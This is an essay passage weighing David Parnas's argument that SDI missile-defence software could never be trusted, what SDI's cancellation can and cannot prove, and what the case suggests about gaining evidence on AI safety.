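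The premise about repair is a partial exception. Parnas assumed that people would repair the software, and that a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time to do it. An AI agent might detect within minutes that a filter was discarding real missiles and lower the threshold before the next wave arrived, which could save many lives. But the United States could not be confident in the agent before its first real use, because nobody could have tested it in such a war either. A mistaken repair might also make the defence worse, with no time to undo it.

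### What the SDI case can prove

The United States never built the SDI shield, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked, or whether engineers would have found an unexpected way to justify confidence in it. The history therefore doesn't show that the sceptics were right, though people who apply Parnas's argument to AI may want to cite it that way.

SDI's end is not good evidence that Parnas was right either, because the programme had many other problems. The weapons it needed were far from ready, the likely cost was enormous, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Someone might think that Parnas had an even chance of being right, and that the shield had a 90 per cent chance of never being built if he was right and an 85 per cent chance if he was wrong. Learning that nobody built it should then raise that person's confidence in Parnas only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

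Building the shield might not have shown whether its software worked. If the Soviet Union had never attacked, the reason could have been that the shield deterred it, that ordinary deterrence still worked, or that it had never wanted a war. The software might have had a fatal flaw for decades without anyone knowing. Even a successful defence would not have refuted Parnas, who argued that no one could be confident beforehand that the software would work.

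The argument persuaded many capable people, including some with directly relevant experience. The Bell Laboratories engineers who wrote to Congress knew from their own work how many errors survive testing. Such agreement is some evidence for the argument, but Brooks, Seitz and McCarthy also knew a great deal about computing and were not persuaded. Views about nuclear policy may have influenced both sides, as McCarthy suspected of his opponents. Checking the argument's premises is therefore a better way to judge it than counting its supporters.

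It would be more informative to collect many cases in which experts declared a system's software untrustworthy before anyone used it, and see how those systems performed. The collection would have to include mistaken warnings, which people tend to forget. Even a long list might contain few systems that, like SDI, allowed no realistic test and no second attempt.

AI will provide more evidence than SDI did, because developers are building it and people use it every day. Developers will learn which safety methods fail as models improve, and how often warnings about new models prove exaggerated. But if a company withholds a system because it cannot show that the system is safe, it may never learn whether its caution was necessary.
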